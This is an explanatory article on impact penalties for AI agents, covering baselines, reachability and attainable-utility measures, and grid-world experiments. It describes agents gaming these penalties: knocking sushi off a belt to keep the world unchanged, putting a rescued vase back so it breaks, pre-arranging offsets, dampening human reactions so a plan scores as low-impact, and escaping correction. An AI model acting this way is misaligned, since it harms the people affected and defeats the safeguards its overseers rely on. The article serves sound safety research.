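# Impact Penalties for AI Agents: Undoing Side Effects, Accepting Shutdown, and What Happens When the Safeguards Fail

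## What is an impact penalty, and how is it calculated?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task does not require. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have worked on these penalties since about 2015. Most of their experiments use very small simulated worlds, where a computer can calculate every quantity in the definitions.

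*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two robots that each do something irreversible. One has to cross a room as fast as it can and breaks a vase that stands on the shortest path. The other breaks eggs to make an omelette. Only the first does anything wrong, because it could have gone around the vase in a few more seconds, while the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible acts would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette. A penalty is more flexible because it can be large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by breaking the vase, but small enough not to outweigh the reward for making the omelette.

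Subtracting points for broken vases protects only vases. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the agent might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that no designer will think of everything. An agent whose reward depends on one feature of the world will sacrifice any amount of the others for a tiny gain in that one. They also argue that unplanned changes are likely to be bad on average, because the present state of things tends to reflect what people prefer. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) divide the true reward into a task part, which designers can specify fairly easily, and an environment part, which covers everything else. A penalty on change roughly approximates the environment part.

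The definitions below use the language of reinforcement learning, in which a program, the *agent*, learns from numerical scores. At every time step the world is in some *state*, a complete description of the world at that moment. The agent takes an *action*, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designers attach to outcomes they want. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. Later rewards count for less because the agent multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 due in two steps is worth 0.81 now. Most of this literature also gives the agent a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing, and treats it as equivalent to the agent being off for that step.

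### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had much more powerful systems in mind than a household robot. Shutting down the internet is one way to filter spam, and killing the patient is one way to get rid of her cancer cells. Their proposal leaves the goal simple, even crude, and adds a general brake:

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility that the AI gets from its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets the weight of R relative to u. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound that the AI can nearly reach without much trouble. Otherwise the AI could always make enough extra paperclips to outweigh a larger R.

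To calculate R, we need another world to compare with this one. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. That comparison only makes sense if switching it on was slightly uncertain, so they imagine the start signal running along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives and ¬X the event that it fails. The AI has low impact if the world given X is not too dissimilar from the world given ¬X. They would also seal the AI in a box so that people can't see that it is on, since seeing it would already make the two worlds differ. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and lead author on the relative reachability paper, credited them on the podcast AXRP with introducing this comparison between acting and not acting.

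A year later, Amodei and colleagues listed the idea among the open problems of AI safety under the name "impact regularizer". They described it as a preference for reaching the goal with minimal side effects, or as a limited "budget" of impact that the agent may use. They also suggested that an agent might learn the regularizer from many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs but should both avoid knocking over furniture.

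The form that later work settled on is the one Krakovna and colleagues wrote down. At every step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

where r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that results, b is the *baseline*, d is the *deviation measure* that turns the difference between s′ and b into a number, and β is the weight of the penalty. Lindner and colleagues use the same expression, with λ for β, and find that it covers most proposals in the literature. It remains the standard description: *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) characterizes the side-effects literature as defining a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action, and penalizing departures from it. Choosing β is a difficulty of its own. Designers can choose b and d separately, and each choice can go wrong separately.

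### What to compare the world with

The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, b = s₀, called the starting-state baseline. It works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, the agent also loses reward for changes it had no part in, so it has a reason to stop people and natural processes from changing anything.

*Interference* means preventing changes that the agent did not cause, in order to keep the penalty low. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in a small grid world modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent can reach its goal square in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. They trained simple learning agents for 10,000 rounds with different penalties and scored the result from 0 (the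 undesired behaviour) to 1 (the desired one). An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since its reward did not depend on what happened to the dish. With the starting-state baseline, agents under the two most refined deviation measures knocked the dish off the belt and scored 0. With baselines built on inaction, the scores were close to 1.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined interference incentives precisely. The definition sets the task reward to zero, which leaves only the penalty (or bonus) for side effects. There is an interference incentive if some policy then does better than the default policy of doing nothing. For example, a world might have just two states, "sandwich" and "no sandwich", and a person who eats the sandwich unless the agent prevents it. Under the starting-state baseline, an agent that does nothing is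 penalized at every step after the meal. It can avoid the penalty by keeping the sandwich from the person, so it has an incentive to interfere.

The remedy is to compare the actual world with the world as it would be *now* if the agent had never acted. This initial inaction baseline, b, is the state reached by starting from s₀ and taking the no-op t times. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for the meal. This definition is close but not identical to Armstrong and Levinstein's, as Lindner and colleagues note. A robot that stands motionless may still affect the people who walk past it, unlike a robot that was never deployed.

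The initial inaction baseline has a side effect called *offsetting*, in which the agent cancels its earlier effects to return to the comparison world. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove it. Here b is the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken all its actual actions up to the previous step and then the no-op instead of its latest action. The penalty counts each action once, when the agent takes it, and is always zero for doing nothing. Designers still favor this baseline for those two properties, as in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

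Turner and colleagues read each baseline as an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. For the starting state, the assumption is that things were fine when the agent arrived. For initial inaction, it is that the processes already under way would have kept things fine. For stepwise inaction, it is that those processes, which include people, keep adjusting to what the agent does, so the right comparison is with the world as it has since adapted.

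Stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end and breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is whole in both the actual world and the baseline. When it breaks, it breaks in both, because the baseline now starts from a state in which the agent has already put the vase on the belt, so the agent is never penalized. The usual fix is the *inaction rollout*, which predicts what would happen from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on, and compares the two predicted futures.

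Turner and colleagues compare the futures at one fixed point, nine steps ahead in their experiments, which is simple but leaves out any later effects. Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole future, giving weight (1 − γ)γᵏ to the situation k steps ahead. In the example of the vase on the belt, each step scores 1 if the agent could still save the vase and 0 after it has broken. In the baseline future the score is always 1, so the weighted average is 1. In the actual future the vase survives for steps 0 and 1 only, so the average is (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². The difference is γ², or about 0.98 when γ = 0.99, so the agent receives nearly the full penalty for a broken vase as soon as it sets the vase on the belt.

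All of this assumes that doing nothing (the "no-op") is harmless and well defined. That is true in a grid world, but Amodei and colleagues observe that suddenly stopping may not be passive at all for a machine carrying a heavy box. Similarly, if a car is on a winding road, the no-op leads to a crash at every moment. Krakovna and colleagues concede that a stepwise penalty would therefore not discourage the agent driving it from spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is minor compared with the crash. Following the road would be a better default for a car, but then somebody has to specify a default for each kind of task, which the no-op had made unnecessary.

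### How to measure the difference

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a wiki about alignment theory, explains why an impact penalty cannot simply count the differences between the baseline and the actual world, even once the baseline is settled. Every movement has some minute physical influence on everything in its future, down to particles on the other side of the galaxy. Every action therefore gets the maximum penalty, and an agent whose options all carry the same penalty chooses as if there were no penalty. The article adds that an agent with a crude model of the world, in which most things do not affect most other things, would look properly cautious in training but lose its caution once its model became accurate.

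Armstrong and Levinstein respond with a coarser description of the world, which goes by the name "twenty billion questions". Choose a huge and varied list of quantities: the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V(w) for the values that all of them take in world w. The penalty is

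R = max over w of |P(V(w) given X) − P(V(w) given ¬X)|

that is, the largest change in the probability of any combination of values that comes from the AI being on. The thought is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities, and that with billions of them it cannot hold them all in place. Probabilities matter here because they separate foreseeable effects from accidental ones. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then tips a close election because of the apricots, the consequence is large but nobody could have predicted it, and the probabilities hardly move.

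Taken literally, the formula can miss large effects if they are spread out over many quantities. With billions of quantities, any one exact combination is extremely improbable whether or not the AI is on, so the differences can all be tiny even if the AI has put the world in a completely different state. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) avoids this by treating each quantity as a feature φᵢ of the state and taking the expected size of the largest gap, max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)|, between the actual state s and the baseline b.

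Designers must still choose which features to measure, and that choice depends on human values. Naiff and Goel retell an example in which an AI calculates that its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone is trivial by comparison. On AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably cannot be useful without some information about what people care about. She thought that a separate low-impact term might still be easier to inspect than a reward function learned as a whole. In small environments, designers can set the feature weights by hand. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes agents that learn to control one chosen variable at a time, and penalizes how far every other variable moves from its starting value, scaled by that variable's range so that none dominates. Because the baseline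 is the starting state, the penalty can also lead agents to interfere with changes they did not cause.

The other family of measures looks at what the agent can still *do* in a state, and leaves aside what the state looks like. The basic quantity is reachability. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state s to state x. Then

reach(s → x) = the expected value of γᴺ, under the policy that makes it highest

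It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0.9 for a state one step away when γ = 0.9, and 0 for a state it can never reach. With γ = 1 the speed no longer matters, and reachability becomes the probability of ever arriving. The simplest measure built on it is *unreachability*:

UR(s; b) = 1 − reach(s → b)

This penalty measures how hard it has become to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 once returning is impossible, so further damage cannot increase it. If an agent has irreversibly broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking a hundred more. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity. It matters most in tasks that require an irreversible action, such as making an omelette. After the agent breaks the first egg, burning down the kitchen adds nothing to the penalty.

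They showed the effect in a world where a box blocks the agent's way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways and can push it back later, but then ends up on the other side of it. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the unreachability measure gives both pushes a penalty of 1. The agent took the short route with every baseline and scored 0. No choice of baseline can fix this, because the problem is in the unreachability measure.

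*Relative reachability* asks about all states instead of one:

RR(s; b) = the average, over all states x, of max(reach(b → x) − reach(s → x), 0)

This measure compares how reachable each state x is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the agent's current state, and counts any loss. Pushing a box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it sideways makes far fewer states unreachable. With this measure, the agents took the longer route and scored close to 1, again with all three baselines. These are best-case scores because the experimenters tried eight values of β for each design and kept the one that produced the best behaviour by the designers' standard, which the agent could not see.

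Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but the difference is smaller than one might hope. Suppose a room contains n vases, each either whole or broken, and nothing else varies, so there are 2ⁿ possible states. Once the agent breaks k vases, it can no longer reach any state in which at least one of those k is whole, and these states make up 1 − 1/2ᵏ of the total. Breaking one vase therefore scores 0.5, breaking ten scores 0.999, and breaking another ninety adds less than 0.001. Weighting the states would change these scores. Krakovna and colleagues do suggest weights, but for a different reason, which is that people value access to some states much more than others.

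Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Each is a reward function g, and V(g, s) is the highest total discounted reward that the agent could collect from state s if it pursued g alone. The measure is

AU(s; b) = the average, over all auxiliary goals g, of |V(g, b) − V(g, s)|

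Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. If there is one goal per vase ("keep this one whole"), the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is a hundred times the penalty for breaking one, so it no longer saturates. In the original version, the agent adds up the differences and divides by the total it could attain by doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. The goals need not be sensible. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, thirty by default, and found that as few as five produced cautious behaviour in their grid worlds. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal goes along with the ability to achieve many others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes an extended form of AUP one of five objectives, ranked in strict order of priority, for an agent that defers to its operators.

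The two formulas treat gains in ability differently. Relative reachability uses a *truncated difference*, max(…, 0), which counts losses of ability and ignores gains. AUP uses an *absolute difference*, which counts both. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains because an agent that escapes correction keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not count this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also makes it harder for the agent to make changes people would welcome. Either kind of difference works with either measure, so one can truncate AUP or take absolute differences in reachability.

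In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same world. So they give it a bonus for being able to carry out a randomly chosen future task. The agent took the sushi in every round when the bonus had no baseline, but never did when a baseline policy filtered out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. A version that estimated the bonus with a small neural network, the only kind that could work in bigger worlds, interfered in 64% of rounds without the baseline and 5% with it. In a world without chance events, the filtered bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which gives that formula a justification it had lacked.

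According to a forum post titled *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, the interference and offsetting in these experiments result from the choice of baseline, although a suitable deviation measure can reduce them. The agent pushes the box into the corner because of the deviation measure, and changing the baseline doesn't help.

### A worked example

Krakovna and colleagues work through a world of four states with two breakable vases. This example adds a fifth state so that the agent can do something reversible. A blue vase and a red vase stand on the floor (*Start*). The agent can lift the blue vase onto a shelf (*Shelf*) and put it back. It can also break the blue vase (*Blue broken*), the red vase (*Red broken*), or one after the other (*Both broken*). Broken vases can't be mended. The agent can't break either vase while the blue one is on the shelf, which keeps the world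 small. Each move takes one step, nothing changes by itself, and γ = 0.9.

Reachability is then a matter of counting steps:

| From | to Start | to Shelf | to Blue broken | to Red broken | to Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Blue broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent first either shelves the blue vase or breaks it. If the world changes only when the agent acts, all three baselines are the same at this point, and b is Start.

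*Unreachability* is 1 minus the value in the first column. It is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 from Shelf, and 1 − 0 = 1 from either Blue broken or Both broken.

*Relative reachability* compares whole rows. Shelving the vase makes Start harder to reach by 0.1, each state with one broken vase harder by 0.09, and Both broken harder by 0.081. Shelf becomes easier to reach, but the truncated difference ignores gains. The losses total 0.361, or about 0.07 when averaged over the five states. Breaking the blue vase makes Start (a loss of 1), Shelf (0.9) and Red broken (0.9) unreachable, for a total loss of 2.8 and an average of 0.56.

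For *attainable utility*, the agent needs auxiliary goals. This example uses three: one gives a point for each step the blue vase is whole, another for each step the red vase is whole, and the third for each step both are broken. A point at every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From Start, the three goals are worth 10, 10 and 8.1, the last because breaking both vases takes two steps. From Shelf, they are worth 10, 10 and 7.29, so the average change from Start is 0.81 / 3 = 0.27. From Blue broken, they are worth 0, 10 and 9. The first goal's value has fallen by 10 and the third's has risen by 0.9. The absolute difference counts both changes, so the average is 10.9 / 3, or about 3.63.

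| Deviation from Start | Blue vase on the shelf | Blue vase broken | Both vases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, losses only | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Attainable utility, losses only | 0.27 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Attainable utility, losses and gains | 0.27 | 3.63 | 7.30 |

The rows use different units, so values can only be compared within a row. Every measure penalizes the reversible act much less than the irreversible one. With γ = 1 the gap would be even wider, because the agent can always put a shelved vase back, so shelving it would incur no penalty under either form of reachability. The last column shows the magnitude problem, since the second vase adds no penalty under unreachability but adds about as much as the first under attainable utility.

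Suppose the agent shelved the blue vase because its task was to sweep the floor, and the game continues after the floor is clean. With relative reachability and the initial inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.07 at every further step until it puts the vase back. With the stepwise baseline, it received the 0.07 penalty only once, when it shelved the vase. Leaving the vase there adds no further penalty, but putting it back adds 0.02 because that is also a change. The deviation measure is the same in both cases, so the choice of baseline determines whether the penalty encourages the agent to undo the effect or leave it alone.

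People who build agents on today's language models are starting to face the question of reversibility in practice. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability as one of its precedents, proposes a shared vocabulary for declaring how reversible an agent's calls to software tools are. But knowing that an effect is reversible does not settle whether the penalty should make the agent reverse it.

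## When does a penalty reward the agent for undoing what it did?

An impact penalty gives the agent a reason to undo an effect whenever undoing it lowers later penalties by more than the reward lost in undoing it. That depends mostly on when the penalty is applied. Designers can subtract it from the reward at every step while the effect lasts, once for each action, or only at the end, based on the final state of the world. For the same act, undoing can greatly increase the agent's total reward, slightly reduce it, or slightly increase it, depending on which option they choose.

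The standard example is a vase on a conveyor belt, which Krakovna and colleagues turned into a small grid world. The belt moves one square after every action, and the vase breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving around. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then stay put. Under some penalties, it collects the 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. *Worrying about the Vase*, a forum post about side effects, quotes an early description by Krakovna, who called this "overcompensation" and attributed it to measures that penalize saving a vase as heavily as breaking one.

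### A penalty at every step

Some invented figures show why. The vase breaks at step 4 if the agent leaves it alone. The agent lifts it off the belt at step 3. If the agent puts it back at step 5, the vase breaks at step 6. The deviation is 0.5 whenever the vase's condition differs from its condition in the comparison world, and 0 when the vase is broken in both. The weight β is 3, and the agent does not discount later rewards.

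The initial inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent never acted, where the vase is broken from step 4 onward. The agent loses 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points for each step with a whole vase. It earns 50 points for saving the vase. If it then leaves the vase off the belt, it loses 18 × 1.5 = 27 points from step 3 to step 20 and ends with 23. If it puts the vase back, it loses only 4.5 points, at steps 3, 4 and 5, and ends with 45.5. The agent therefore gains 22.5 points by putting the vase back on the belt, which destroys it.

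No value of β makes lifting the vase and then leaving it alone the best plan. Putting the vase back spares the agent 15 steps of penalty, worth 15 × 0.5 × β = 7.5β, which is a gain for any positive β. If β is small, the gain is small, but the agent still takes it because it has already collected its reward and loses no points by moving. If β is above about 33, even three steps of penalty add up to more than 50 points, so the agent doesn't rescue the vase at all.

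This problem also depends on how the designers reward the task. They give the 50 points once, when the agent lifts the vase, and the agent keeps them whatever happens next. If they instead spread the 50 points over the 18 steps, the agent would get about 2.8 points for each step in which the rescued vase is still whole. Putting the vase back would then avoid a penalty of 1.5 points a step but lose 2.8 points of reward, so the agent would leave it where it was. The agent has a reason to undo its work only if it keeps the reward afterward and the penalty would otherwise continue.

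According to Naiff and Goel, an agent can end up in this position because the low-impact requirement did not apply when it acted, or because another incentive outweighed the requirement, as the 50 points do here. From then on, the initial inaction baseline pushes the agent to reverse its actions as far as it can, regardless of any harm this causes.

### One penalty per action

The stepwise inaction baseline changes the comparison world after every action. At step 3, the alternative to lifting the vase is doing nothing for that one step. An inaction rollout predicts that the vase would then break, so the agent loses 1.5 points for rescuing it. At step 4, the agent and the comparison agent both do nothing, so there is no penalty. If the agent keeps doing nothing until step 20, it ends with 48.5 points.

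Under this baseline, the agent is penalized for putting the vase back at step 5. The baseline takes the rescue as given, so the comparison world contains a whole vase beside the belt, while the actual future contains a broken one. The agent loses another 1.5 points for this new deviation and ends with 47, whereas the same act earned it 22.5 points under the other baseline.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early forum post on attainable utility preservation, turns this into a lemma. Write Pₖ for the penalty on the agent's k-th action. The lemma states that no further action can make the total penalty smaller:

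P₀ + P₁ + … + Pₙ + Pₙ₊₁ ≥ P₀ + P₁ + … + Pₙ

The proof is that each Pₖ is a weighted sum of absolute differences in attainable utility, which are never negative, so adding Pₖ to a sum cannot lower it. The same holds for relative reachability, because max(…, 0) is never negative either.

The lemma alone does not show that the agent has no reason to undo what it did. A penalty at every step against the initial inaction baseline is also a sum of numbers that are never negative, yet the agent that puts the vase back avoids 22.5 points of future penalty, even though it does not recover the 4.5 it has already incurred. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty, and this property together with the lemma removes the reason to undo. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent can avoid all future penalties by standing still. No action has a penalty below zero, so no action can beat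 that, and the agent will put the vase back only if its task rewards it for doing so. This is equally true when people would like the agent to clean up after itself.

The post also covers how to treat penalties the agent has already incurred. In the first version, the agent compared plans by their future penalties and ignored past ones. If it expected to gain from pressing a button, it would keep pressing even after repeated bad luck, because the penalties from earlier presses didn't count against the next plan. The revised version carries past penalties forward and subtracts them from any plan that contains an action, but not from a plan of pure inaction. This still gives the agent no reason to undo anything, because past penalties count against a restoring act as much as any other act and so favour stopping.

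The lemma covers only *ex post* offsetting (the post's term), where the agent first has an effect and then cancels it. In *ex ante* offsetting, the agent arranges the cancellation beforehand. Suppose that before touching the vase, it mounts a spring arm beside the belt that will push any rescued vase back on a few steps later. At that point the vase is going to break with or without the arm, so mounting the arm adds almost no penalty. When the agent then lifts the vase, the rollouts end with a broken vase whether or not the agent lifts it, so most of the 1.5-point penalty for the rescue disappears. The agent collects its reward and the vase still breaks, without any later action by the agent. In the post's own example, an agent expects its plan to provoke a large human reaction and takes steps in advance to dampen that reaction so that the plan will score as low-impact.

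As a remedy, the post proposes "intent verification", an extra penalty on any action that does not make the agent's own task more attainable than doing nothing would. Mounting the spring arm fails this test because it does not help the agent earn the 50 points. But the test works only if the designers divide behaviour into small enough actions. If "go to the store and buy food" counts as one action, the agent could do something useful and mount the arm as part of it. The post says that the test may be too strict, but that this is better than being too lax. It argues for intent verification without testing it, and the published grid-world tests of offsetting cover only undoing after the fact.

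A comment under another forum post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, describes a further problem with the stepwise comparison. If the penalty ignores how people react to the agent's actions, the agent has a reason to bring about its effects through people. For example, it could persuade a bystander to put the vase back instead of using a spring arm.

The two baselines are the ends of a scale. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps and compares the result with τ steps of doing nothing. In effect, this restarts the initial inaction baseline every τ steps, so the agent again has a reason to undo its actions within each window. Suppose a window opens when the agent lifts the vase, and the penalty applies at every step inside it. With a window of five steps, the agent loses 7.5 points if it leaves the vase alone and 4.5 if it puts it back,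 so it gains 3 by putting the vase back and breaking it. With a window of three steps, it gains nothing. Once the window closes, the new baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent no longer has a reason to break it. The length of the window therefore determines how long after an act the agent still has a reason to reverse it.

### A penalty on the final state

Designers can also base the penalty only on the agent's final impact. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) propose distance-impact penalties, which use a measure of distance between states, and prove that the size of the penalty depends only on the final impact. The agent still receives a penalty term at every step, but the terms are designed so that the contributions from states between the first and the last cancel.

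Write D(t) for the distance between the actual state and the baseline state at time t. In the form that Naiff and Goel give, the penalty for the step from t to t + 1 is

γ · D(t + 1) − D(t)

so the agent pays for increases in distance and gets a refund for decreases. The discount factor γ also shrinks each step's penalty by γᵗ. Over three steps, the discounted penalties are

- γ · D(1) − D(0)
- γ² · D(2) − γ · D(1)
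- γ³ · D(3) − γ² · D(2)

The terms γ · D(1) and γ² · D(2) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, leaving γ³ · D(3) − D(0). Over T steps, this telescoping sum is γᵀ · D(T) − D(0). If the actual world and the baseline start out the same, D(0) is zero and the total penalty is γᵀ · D(T), whatever route the agent took.

In the vase example with γ = 1 and the same initial inaction baseline, lifting the vase raises the distance from 0 to 0.5, and the agent loses 1.5 points. The distance stays the same while the vase stands beside the belt, so those steps add no penalty. If the agent then puts the vase back and it breaks, the distance falls to 0 and the agent regains the 1.5 points.

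| When the penalty falls due | Vase stays off the belt | Agent puts it back | Gain from putting it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step, initial inaction baseline | 50 − 27 = 23 | 50 − 4.5 = 45.5 | +22.5 |
| Once per action, stepwise baseline | 50 − 1.5 = 48.5 | 50 − 3 = 47 | −1.5 |
| Final state only, initial inaction baseline | 50 − 1.5 = 48.5 | 50 − 0 = 50 | +1.5 |

So a penalty on the final state still rewards undoing, though far less than a penalty applied at every step. Changing β scales the gains in the last column but doesn't change their signs. The size of the gains matters when undoing itself reduces the agent's reward. If each move lost the agent a point and putting the vase back took three moves, an agent with the final-state penalty would leave the vase alone, while an agent penalized at every step would still break it.

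A penalty at every step also gives the agent a reason to undo its effects quickly, because each step of delay subtracts another 1.5 points. With the final-state penalty, the agent can wait until just before the end, and temporary effects are not penalized. An agent that floods a room and drains it in time receives no penalty for the flood, provided that the distance measure detects no lasting difference.

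The cancellation works with any baseline, and the baseline determines what counts as undoing. Suppose D measures the distance from the starting state, in which the vase is whole. A broken vase at the end is then further from the baseline than a whole one beside the belt, so the final-state penalty protects the vase. But a starting-state baseline generally also gives the agent a reason to stop other things from changing.

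Expressions of the form γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, have a longer history in reinforcement learning. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng and colleagues studied giving a learning agent extra rewards to guide it towards its goal. They proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best, and that any other form can change it unless one makes further assumptions about the world. They also traced some well-known failures of the practice to extra rewards of other forms. An agent that gains reward for removing a mess, but loses none for making one, does best by making messes to remove. The telescoping form prevents this because the agent loses as much reward for making the mess as it gains for removing it.

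Under their theorem, a distance-impact penalty can influence what the agent does only through the final term, γᵀ · D(T), which is left over when an episode ends. Without that term, the penalty would never change the best policy and so couldn't prevent side effects. The penalty therefore fades as episodes get longer. With γ = 0.99, the factor γᵀ is 0.82 after 20 steps but 0.007 after 500, so a penalty at the end barely deters an agent that collects its reward early. Designers who want the final state to count must keep γ very close to 1 or the episodes short.

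Griffin and colleagues found that the penalties prevented side effects in a range of grid worlds and still let the agents complete their tasks. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a badly specified penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, and they bounded the error when those conditions fail. The method also works directly with model-free learning algorithms, which learn from experience without needing to predict what their actions will lead to.

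### The grid-world comparison

The fullest test of how baselines and deviation measures combine is still the one in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, which used toy worlds. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, and they had a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if they had done nothing.

The experiment combined the three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measure, giving 24 designs. Unreachability had a discounted version (γ = 0.99) and an undiscounted one (γ = 1). Relative reachability had the same two versions, each counting either losses only or both losses and gains. Attainable utility also counted either losses only or both, but was always discounted because the undiscounted calculations did not converge.

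The agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Its share of random exploratory moves fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000, and for the last 1,000 it followed what it had learned. The experimenters averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept only the best one for each design, so a design that scored 0 had failed at all eight.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi: leaves the dish alone | Box: keeps it out of the corner | Vase: leaves it off the belt |
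|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | yes | no | yes |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | no | yes | yes |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | no | yes | yes |
| Initial inaction | Unreachability | yes | no | only if undiscounted |
| Initial inaction | Relative reachability | yes | yes | only if undiscounted, losses only |
| Initial inaction | Attainable utility | yes | yes | sometimes with losses only, otherwise no |
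| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | yes | yes | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | yes | yes | yes |

Some of the passes are weak evidence that a penalty works. The agent with the unreachability penalty and the starting-state baseline left the sushi alone only because it could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices. In the box world, where the agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one for each move, an agent without any penalty scored 0, so the unreachability penalty made no difference there.

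The starting-state baseline does well with the vase and usually badly with the sushi for the same reason. In both worlds the belt carries something towards its end, and the baseline favours keeping that thing as it was, whether it is the vase, which people want kept, or the sushi, which they want eaten. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in the vase world, so the offsetting there came entirely from the penalty that was supposed to make the agent safer.

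Relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. So did one design with the initial inaction baseline, undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses. A three-state world shows why. The vase is either *Safe* (whole and off the belt), *On the belt* or *Broken*. The agent can move the vase from Safe to the belt in one step, and the vase breaks one step later and stays broken. After the agent has rescued the vase, it is Safe in the agent's world but Broken in the comparison world.

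The agent can reach all three states from Safe, but only Broken from Broken. It has therefore lost no options compared with the baseline and has gained two. If speed doesn't matter, a measure that counts only losses is exactly zero. With a discount of 0.9, there is a small loss, because the agent would need two steps to reach Broken and the baseline is already there. Reachability of Broken is 0.81 from Safe and 1 from the baseline, so the loss is 0.19, or 0.06 when averaged over the three states. If the measure also counts gains, the two extra options add a great deal to it.

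| Deviation while the vase is safe | Discounted (γ = 0.9) | Undiscounted (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0.19 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, losses only | 0.06 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains | 0.70 | 0.67 |

All six values drop to zero once the vase is broken in both worlds. In the four versions with positive values in the table, the agent can therefore lower its penalty by putting the vase back. Those four failed in the experiment, and the two with zeros passed. By the same reasoning, discounted attainable utility should fail even when it penalises only losses, since some of its goals favour a broken vase and the agent would reach one later. In the experiment, this version avoided offsetting some of the time, and Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the learning had not converged.

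The argument applies beyond vases. In a world without chance events, no action can make an unreachable state reachable, because any state the agent can reach after acting was already reachable before. So once the agent has lost an option, it cannot reduce the penalty by getting that option back. If it can still undo an effect completely, it has lost no options and there was no penalty to reduce.

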